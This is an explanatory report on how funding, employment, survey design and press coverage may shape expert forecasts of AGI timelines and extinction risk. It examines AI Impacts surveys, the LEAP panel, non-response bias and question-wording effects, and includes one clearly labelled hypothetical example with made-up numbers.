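# How funding and media coverage shape expert forecasts of AGI timelines and risks

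## What AGI forecasts are and how money or publicity could change them

An AGI forecast is an estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, or of how much harm it is likely to do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though forecasters define it in several ways. Estimates of arrival, called timelines, usually give the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist. Estimates of harm usually give the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

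Experts disagree widely about AGI timelines and risks, and many of them are paid by organisations with an interest in the answer, including AI companies, foundations concerned about AI, think tanks and universities. Those ties might change what experts forecast, or they might change only who gets asked, quoted and believed. Forecasts alone are rarely enough to tell which, because the same gap between two groups can have several causes.

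### The kinds of forecast and who pays for them

In a mass survey, thousands of published researchers answer the same questions. AI Impacts, a small research group, has run the best-known series of these surveys since 2016. Researchers answered the latest one in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports them.

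A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly to track how their views change. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also asks the same questions of superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their measured record of accuracy. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the newest dates from both groups.

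In a scenario report, a few authors write out a possible course of events, usually based on a quantitative model. The AI Futures Project became known for one called *AI 2027*. Its members still revise their dates every few months, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them sharply earlier in November 2026. Company leaders also give dates, in interviews and essays. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology blogger, compared their dates with the LEAP panel's.

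AGI forecasts overlap more in their funders than in their methods. AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project all depend on grants or donations. The first two have received grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that funds work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Ajeya Cotra developed her Biological Anchors forecasting model at the same foundation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's 2020 median as about 2050. RAND, a US policy research organisation, produced that review with operating income and philanthropic gifts, and states that donors have no influence over its findings. AI company leaders are paid by the firms whose progress they predict, and usually own shares in them.

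| Kind | Source and date of forecast | Milestone | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass survey | Portfolio, on AI Impacts, December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| Expert panel | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists: a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
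| Superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Scenario authors | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Company leaders | Wladawsky-Berger, December 2025 | Human-level AI | 2026–2029 |

These figures answer different questions. The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the panel's quartiles imply a 50% date between 2050 and 2065. Wording matters even more in the mass survey. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be fully automated, instead of when machines could do every task, the 50% date moved from 2042 to 2098.

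A looser definition of AGI produces earlier forecasts. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), from the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports a poll of 103 researchers that the news outlet Cybernews ran in the first days of October 2026. Cybernews asked about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that it already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years. So two groups of published researchers can give very different answers less than two years apart. But definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

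### Five reasons why two groups may differ

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable systems. At least five explanations, including the effect of a lab salary, would produce this pattern.

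A group's forecasts can reflect a selection effect, in which people with certain views joined the group, received an invitation or chose to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in the 40–60% range. AI researchers had given a median of 5% to a nearly identical question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Selection could produce such a gap without money changing anyone's views, since worried people are more likely to attend. The two surveys also differed in wording, answer format and date, so selection may not explain all of the roughly tenfold difference. Selection also affects who works in the field, because someone who expects AGI in ten years has more reason to apply to a lab or a safety organisation than someone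 who expects it in fifty.

Or one group may simply know more. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect an AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change. A change in their incentives would be a poor explanation for such a sudden shift with a specific cause.

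In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that forecasters should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. He may be right, but companies have a conflict of interest when they describe themselves, and it is normal to discount their accounts until an outsider has looked. Inside data also leads people to different conclusions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI, and concludes that real work falls far short of what influential forecasts project. He uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released it in comparable detail, so the two camps are partly looking at different companies.

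An incentive effect on belief is harder to see, because the person sincerely comes to hold the view that is rewarded, perhaps by interpreting each ambiguous result slightly in its favor. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews with current and former lab employees, describes Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind inviting viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. His statement could reflect selection (people who stop believing this leave) or an incentive effect (people who stay find reasons to believe it), and interviews cannot show which.

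Experts can strategically change what they say in public without changing what they believe. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, claimed that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). This is one person's account, given as he left in protest, and outsiders cannot check what the executives said in private. Money can also affect forecasts through prediction markets, where participants bet on outcomes. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with stakes in AI companies may have reason to distort these markets, and that long-range questions with few bettors are the easiest to move.

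Selective reporting can distort forecasts as the public sees them even when forecasters are candid, because only some of their answers get passed on. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it. An editor could write an alarming or a reassuring headline from those answers without misquoting anyone. Forecasters sometimes report selectively too. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability) moved from 2027 to 2028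 during work on *AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 at the centre because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

### Incentives can push either way

A company that says AGI is near may attract investors and recruits. It may also gain from playing down the danger, since frightened legislators write stricter laws. Commercial interest could therefore make its timelines too short and its risk estimates too low. "Hype" would explain the short timelines but not the low risk estimates. Coxon's story, if true, describes executives who sound calmer than they feel.

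Safety organisations may gain from urgency, because donors give more readily to a problem that cannot wait. But the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A group that cared only about alarm would not have published the first revision. The group might still lean towards urgency on average, but two revisions are too few to tell.

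Academics have interests too. A professor whose grants support an alternative to today's methods gains if those methods turn out to be insufficient, while a professor who studies AI risk has the opposite interest. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of the researchers said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, which fits the first interest but may well be true. Almost any forecast can be explained by incentives after the fact, so such an explanation is testable only if someone predicts in advance how funding should change forecasts.

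### A 13-year gap, divided among its causes

In a hypothetical example with made-up numbers, the press reports that AI company staff expect AGI in 2032 and academics expect it in 2045.

A researcher first collects every answer, including those that no newspaper quoted. The full medians are 2033 for company staff and 2044 for academics, a gap of 11 years, so selective reporting accounted for 2 of the 13 years. She then asks the same people the same question again, guaranteeing anonymity. The academics' median is still 2044, but the company staff's is now 2034. Company staff giving strategic answers in public therefore accounts for 1 year, and the other 10 years are real disagreement.

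Measuring selection requires following the same people over time. In an older panel, the company staff had a median forecast of 2039 while they still worked at universities, compared with 2044 for colleagues who never left. Five years of the gap therefore existed before any company hired them. The other five appeared after they changed jobs, when their median fell to 2034 and the stayers' median did not move.

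But the job brought both inside information and a financial stake, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. To separate them, she shows the company's internal results to a randomly chosen half of the academics, whose median forecast becomes 3 years earlier than that of the other half. If the staff learned the same things and reacted in the same way, information explains 3 years of their change, which leaves 2 years for the effect of the incentive on belief. A more direct test would give randomly chosen forecasters shares in an AI company, show all the forecasters identical evidence, and check whether the shareholders' forecasts shift relative to the others'.

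Real data would be messier. New colleagues can change a person's mind with no money involved, and that influence would be counted in the 2 leftover years. Some people change jobs because their view has just changed, so the "before" view has to be measured well before the move. The parts also might not add up to the total, since inside information may move believers more than sceptics.

Existing studies contain parts of this design. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first wave in 2025 and the eighth in 2026, and repeated answers like these could reveal the effect of a job change. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes an MIT study in which 272 experts rated AI risks anonymously over three rounds, a format meant to limit pressure to conform. But without public answers from the same 272 people, we can't compare what they say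 publicly with what they say anonymously.

Scoring forecasts helps show who was right. In spring 2026, LEAP asked forecasters for the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI company staff are more accurate than academics on many such questions, better information becomes the more likely reason for their shorter AGI timelines. If their errors consistently suit their employers, selection or incentives become more likely, but scores alone aren't enough to tell which. Sarma and colleagues point out that short-range accuracy may not carry over to AGI forecasts.

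### Conflicts of interest, and agreement between groups

A conflict of interest is a reason to check a forecast, and to give it less weight when no check is possible, but it is not evidence about AI. The people with the largest stakes are often the first to see the newest systems, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace pointed in the same direction as the companies' own earlier statements. The mass survey's HLMI date has also moved towards the company leaders' dates, from 2047 in the 2023 wave to 2042 in the next, although most of its respondents probably work elsewhere. This doesn't show that the leaders' dates are right, but a reader who ignored them because of the conflict of interest would have lost some information.

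Agreement between groups is weaker evidence than it looks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, several universities, and organisations that work on AI safety and governance. One employer's influence can't explain why such a mixed group signed the same paper. But a lab and a safety organisation may both benefit from the belief that AGI is close, and it is hard to tell a shared bias from a real consensus. The groups also overlap. The economist Anton Korinek, one of the co-authors, lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations.

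The groups also talk to each other. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an annual conference in Berkeley that brings together AI researchers, lab executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates across surveys, markets and models is a stronger signal because the methods are independent, but this seems to overstate how independent the methods are. In their acknowledgements, they thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, who built two of the forecasts under review, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of fast timelines. Seeking their comments is good practice, but it shows how small this community is. Agreement should count for more when the parties stand to gain from opposite answers, such as when a company that dislikes regulation and a charity that campaigns for it give the same high estimate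 of the danger.

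## How surveys choose their respondents and word their questions

A sponsor can change a survey's estimate of AI risk by choosing whom to ask. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports median answers of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts and 4.75% for general experts on existential risk. The last group's median was about 12 times that of the superforecasters, though the group had only 15 members.

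Recruiting through personal contacts gives a sponsor even more influence over who takes part. For example, the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed lab employees such as Mary Phuong and Neel Nanda. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that safety staff are overrepresented. Palisade admits this, and the interviews are still useful testimony, but they can't show how common a view is inside the labs.

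### From a list of authors to a date

AI Impacts leaves itself much less choice over whom to survey, because it writes to everyone who recently published at certain AI venues and whose email address it can find. In 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Authors from the new venues had similar opinions to authors from the old ones.

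Outsiders can check a rule like this, but it misses researchers who don't publish. According to Portfolio, the team behind the December 2024 wave thinks it probably reached too few people at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. So the mix of respondents can change over time even if AI Impacts doesn't change the rule.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, says in the *FAQ* on its method that researchers get an advance notice, an invitation, an offer of $50 and several reminders. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people who worry about extinction had no special reason to open it. It linked to earlier surveys, but Grace argues that a reader would have to search those pages to find the extinction questions.

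AI Impacts then assigns questions to respondents at random. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, which lets AI Impacts cover more topics and test different wordings of the same question. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined in terms of tasks, would arrive. Another 774 did so for full automation of labour (FAOL), which is defined in terms of occupations. About half of all respondents got "fixed-probabilities" questions, in which they estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest got "fixed-years" questions, in which they estimated the chance within set periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI.

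Either way, each person supplies three points, each made up of a number of years *t* and a probability *p*. AI Impacts turns these points into a curve with a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves with two adjustable parameters, *k* and *θ*. If F(t; k, θ) is the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years, AI Impacts chooses the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible for that person:

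(p₁ − F(t₁; k, θ))² + (p₂ − F(t₂; k, θ))² + (p₃ − F(t₃; k, θ))²

The survey then averages all respondents' probability curves, year by year, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047 for HLMI. Because 2047 comes from the averaged curve, the typical respondent may not have given that year.

A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through all three points of a respondent's forecast. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes a respondent who gave full automation of labor (FAOL) or a similar milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve implied 99.98%. But using curves that match all three points exactly hardly changed the overall result.

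The averaging matters more, because an ordinary average almost ignores how extreme a low answer is. For example, 10% and 1% average to 5.5%, while 10% and 0.1% average to 5.05%, although the sceptic in the second pair gives a chance ten times smaller. Averaging the years would be worse, because a few enormous answers dominate the result. In the fixed-probabilities version, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, and the median was 70. Adamczewski uses the median of the curves instead, but he has very low confidence that this is an improvement.

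### Who answers, and who does not

| Wave | Venues | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 2 | 738 | About 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | About 10% |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 bounced. The 2,778 responses represent a 15% response rate among the remaining addresses. For the 2024 wave, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and later removed 472 responses (23%) from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes this wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023.

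Grace argues that her survey's 15% response rate is normal. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another team's recent survey of AI researchers was 53% larger than hers and had a 4% response rate. These comparisons are fair, but a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary of the 2023 results, objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

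AI Impacts replies that few people left the 2023 survey midway. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the final page, and on average 96% of people who saw a normal question answered it. Grace calculated that even in the worst case, where the least concerned 5% dropped out and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5%. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. So sceptics didn't quit in large numbers, and most of the people missing from the results never started the survey.

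Some of those invited may have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos: the University of Oxford, its Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit known for its warnings about AI), AI Impacts, or none. Before the reminders, the response rate was 8–9% for every combination of logos. It varied more between combinations of names, but with no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high when the invitation named only Oxford and especially low when it named both Oxford and its institute.

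Grace says the trial was not a careful experiment. She sent invitations in small batches, one after another, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, and concentrated on whatever seemed to be working. The trial also measured how many people replied, not what they answered. If a safety organisation's logo attracted 100 worried researchers and put off 100 unworried ones, the response rate would stay the same but the results would change.

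AI Impacts also looked up demographic details for a large number of non-respondents in 2023. Women took part at about 66% of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population, so their lower participation can't change the overall results much. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI earlier and gave higher extinction risks, so their underrepresentation probably makes the survey understate concern. These findings are decent evidence against large demographic bias, but respondents could still differ in their views on AI from non-respondents of the same sex and background.

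The best way to check whether very worried respondents skewed the results is to look at those who had thought little about the subject. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", and this group probably includes most members of the AI safety community. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of extinction-level risk was 5%, the same as for all respondents. An influx of people already very worried about AI therefore can't explain the 5% median.

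But the commenter was worried about the opposite group, the researchers who find the subject silly and delete the email. They are missing from the "very little" group too. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't taken part, and 12 people out of tens of thousands did. Two of the 12 mentioned consequences they wanted to prevent, such as "long-term" risks taking attention away from present problems. Grace also ran a tiny informal poll, which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had reasons related to their opinions, though she doubts the share is that high.

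A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 found less concern. They asked authors from NeurIPS and ICML about the long-run effects of HLMI, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted (20%) took part. The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in AI Impacts' 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap may mean little, since it is only three percentage points and the surveys had different organisers and dates. Zhang's survey had a higher response rate than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but that doesn't clearly explain the gap, because AI Impacts' 2016 survey also had a somewhat higher rate and still got 5%.

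### What the missing answers could change

It is possible to calculate how much damage non-response could do. Suppose that a share *r* of the invited researchers reply, that a share *a* of those who reply hold some view, and that a share *b* of the others hold it. The share of all invited researchers who hold the view is then:

r × a + (1 − r) × b

In 2023, 15% of the people invited to take the survey responded, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Nobody knows what share of non-respondents hold this view. Without assumptions about them, the share of everyone invited who hold it could be anywhere from 5.7%, if no non-respondents do (0.15 × 0.38), to 90.7%, if all of them do. If non-respondents are half as likely as respondents to hold the view, 19% of them do, and the overall share is about 22%.

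A lower response rate widens the range of possible results. In the December 2024 wave, about 10% responded, and 51% of those who answered an extinction question gave at least a 10% chance. Among everyone invited, the share who would give that answer could be anywhere from 5.1%, if no nonrespondents would, to 95.1%, if all of them would. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give it, the share would be 28%.

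Neither end of these ranges is believable, since each would require all non-respondents to agree with one another. But a small difference between respondents and non-respondents can still move the headline median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median for all invited researchers is at least 5% only if at least half of them would do the same, which requires about 49% of non-respondents to do so. If only 45% of non-respondents would have, the true median is below 5%. Grace is right that safety enthusiasts didn't create the 5% figure, but a moderate shortage of sceptics among respondents could have raised the median to that level.

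The broader finding is much harder to overturn. Fewer than a fifth of all invited researchers would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance only if the share among non-respondents were below about 13%, compared with 58% among respondents. AI Impacts found no sign of a difference that large in any of its checks. The survey is therefore good evidence that at least a sizeable minority of published AI researchers take these outcomes seriously, though it is weak evidence for the exact median.

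### How wording moves the answer

The wording of a question can change the answers more than any plausible non-response bias would. The table compares results from a single 2023 survey in which AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone, year of 50% chance | Every task (HLMI): 2047 | Every occupation (FAOL): 2116 |
| Answer format, time to a 50% chance of HLMI | Fixed probabilities: 17 years | Fixed years: 34 years |
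| Extinction-level risk, median | Any effect of AI advances: 5% | Human inability to control AI: 10% |

Respondents asked when machines could do every task (HLMI) gave much earlier dates than those asked when machines could do every job (FAOL), even though jobs consist of tasks. The gap was more than 60 years in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and 56 years in the 2024 wave. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point out that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL group also first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may lead people to give later dates. Asking the HLMI group the same preliminary questions would test this.

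The answer format changed the forecasts even though both groups were dating the same event. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median respondent expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years. In the other group, which was asked directly for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. AI Impacts combines the two formats to get its estimate of 24 years, or 2047. A sponsor who had used only the first format would have published a date of about 2040, and one who had used only the second would have published about 2057. AI Impacts also asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Extrapolating from the answers gave a median of 19 years.

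Respondents asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI gave a median of 10%, while those asked about AI causing these outcomes in any way gave 5%. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause them and can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. The difference is smaller than the medians suggest, because people choose round numbers. In the narrower version 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, against 47% in the general one, and those four points were enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. With groups of 661 and 1,321 people, a gap of that size could be chance. The median on the general question also rose to 10% in the December 2024 wave, and since a small shift can move the median between round numbers, the apparent doubling may reflect a modest change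 in opinion.

The choice of average also affects how high the reported risk looks. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the general question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. The researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Both averages are accurate, but neither shows how much the respondents disagreed. The mean also depends on the question's format. When AI Impacts asked people to divide 100% among five outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, the mean for "extremely bad" was only 9%.

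The largest framing effect comes from outside the AI Impacts survey. Karger and colleagues gave some lay people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than answers given in the usual percentage format. A drop of six full orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

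Grace doubts that people write "5%" simply to mean "very unlikely". She argues that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance and wants a whole number would naturally write 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave 10% or 50%, which is hard to read as an attempt to write a tiny number. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures, although they have had more time to notice such a mistake. These are good arguments, and as far as she knows the effect has appeared only once. But AI researchers aren't trained forecasters, and offering the "1 in X" format to a random half of them would give better evidence than these arguments do.

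Other question formats measure different things. In a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio describes, only 3% answered an open question by naming existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation. In 2022 another team asked authors in computational linguistics whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. A newspaper could use these surveys to report that 3%, 36% or half of researchers fear disaster, depending on how it defines "fear".

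### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in its median forecast is less likely to come from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asks them for specific, numerical predictions that it can later score. A Bloomberg article, which Insider.gr reported in Greek, calls the institute's polls the best such effort known to the writer.

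Asking different groups the same questions also shows how the choice of respondents affects the results. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts, according to Portfolio. For example, experts thought that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

LEAP has these advantages, but it requires more discretion in choosing respondents. AI Impacts can write to everyone on a list, whereas an institute that wants a mixed panel has to decide how many of each kind of expert to recruit. People who agree to answer questions about AI for years also probably find the subject more important than their colleagues do. Scoring the panel's forecasts for accuracy doesn't show whether its members are typical of experts in their fields.

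Even a careful organisation can misdescribe its own question, as the institute did when reporting one of LEAP's early results. It said that the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid progress" scenario. The question had asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose that scenario, and the institute later corrected its description. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if she expected about a quarter of her colleagues to choose "rapid progress". So could a panellist who thought there was a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would agree about it.

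The institute's 2026 question about AGI also depends on the panel's future opinion, but respondents forecast when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which gives a real probability distribution over dates. The forecast is still about the panellists as well as machines, so who is on the panel could affect the outcome.

### How much freedom this leaves a sponsor

A sponsor could have shifted the results of the 2023 survey without asking a leading question or making a false statement. Asking only about tasks, in the fixed-probabilities format, would have produced a date of about 2040. A sponsor who wanted a later date could have asked about occupations in the fixed-years format, where the median respondent gave just a 10% chance of full automation within 50 years. On risk, reporting the mean instead of the median would have raised the estimate from 5% to 16%.

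AI Impacts has given up much of this freedom by keeping its questions almost identical since 2016 and publishing the results of all the versions. Repeating the questions preserves the original designers' choices, including any bad ones, but makes it difficult to deliberately steer the results between surveys by adjusting the wording to suit the latest debate. Grace denies having any real incentive to please her funders.

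Researchers also choose how to analyze the answers and which result to headline. Adamczewski used the public data to combine the HLMI and FAOL answers, and the median of the curves gave a 50% date of 2073, 26 years later than the figure most people have seen. AI Impacts plans to use his code for future waves. His version isn't neutral either, since it combines two questions that respondents may have understood quite differently. He advises against publishing a single year and suggests saying that experts give full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Even this hides a lot of disagreement, since the middle half of the experts gave probabilities ranging from 1% to 60% for 2048. He also found that other people repeat the HLMI date far more often than the FAOL date, so some of the selection happens after the survey is published.

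Two experiments would reduce the remaining uncertainty about how the results depend on who answers. Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50. If AI Impacts chose them at random and many more of them replied, any difference between their answers and everyone else's would indicate the direction of non-response bias. Repeating the 2022 logo trial with proper randomisation would indicate how the sponsor's name shifts the results, provided that AI Impacts compared answers as well as response rates. A company with no interest in AI risk could send half of the invitations, and a safety organisation could send the other half.

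## Industry employment and the forecasts of company researchers and leaders

Grace and colleagues report that industry and academic researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave the same median estimate of extinction-level risk, 5%. If a company salary led researchers to play down the dangers of AI, the industry estimate should have been lower. Industry respondents were only a little more hopeful about the benefits. On the question about five possible outcomes of HLMI, they gave a median probability of 12.75% to "extremely good" and 30% to "on balance good", compared with 10% and 25% in academia. The medians for neutral and bad outcomes were the same.

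Region of undergraduate study made more difference than employer. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median extinction risk of 10% and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Citation count and years in the field had no significant effect on HLMI dates. The paper doesn't describe any difference in dates by employer, so it can't show whether company staff expect HLMI sooner.

Its breakdowns also deserve some caution, because the appendix that contains them contradicts itself on another point. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought most about the subject gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but in the next table the same group's median for those outcomes is 5%.

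### What "industry" means in these surveys

Industry respondents in the AI Impacts survey are people who work for any company and publish at one of the survey's six venues. Perhaps only a few of them work at frontier companies.

The answers of such a small group may barely affect a median. Suppose that one industry respondent in ten worked at a frontier company, and that the other nine answered like the survey's respondents as a whole. The industry median would have been below 10% even if every frontier employee had given extremely bad outcomes a 50% chance, and at least 5% even if they had all said 0%. The matching medians are therefore decent evidence about AI researchers at companies in general, but they are compatible with almost any view inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

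Later surveys haven't filled this gap. Neither Portfolio's account of the December 2024 wave nor AI Impacts' summary page splits the results by employer. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't separate company staff from other experts in its LEAP results. The LEAP panel includes industry leaders and answers new questions every month, so publishing that split would be an easy way to learn more.

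Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including participants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, as well as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the participants from frontier companies. This is a reason to investigate whether the two groups differ more generally, but the sample was too small to measure that difference and was not randomly selected.

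### Beliefs about AGI by career

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked 111 people with machine learning experience to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

| Statement (average rating) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
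|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

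Industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, as we would expect if incentives affected their answers. But the percentages that Field gives for each career fit only 86 answers, which would mean about 14 people from industry and 8 from safety research. With groups this small, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.36 points between industry and academia, more than the actual difference of 0.30. The gap between safety researchers and academics was 1.70 points, nearly four times what chance would typically produce. That gap is probably real, although most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

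The industry group was also no more confident than the academics that existing methods can produce AGI. A sample of fourteen people is too small to settle whether working at a company makes researchers believe in their employer's approach, but this result doesn't support that idea.

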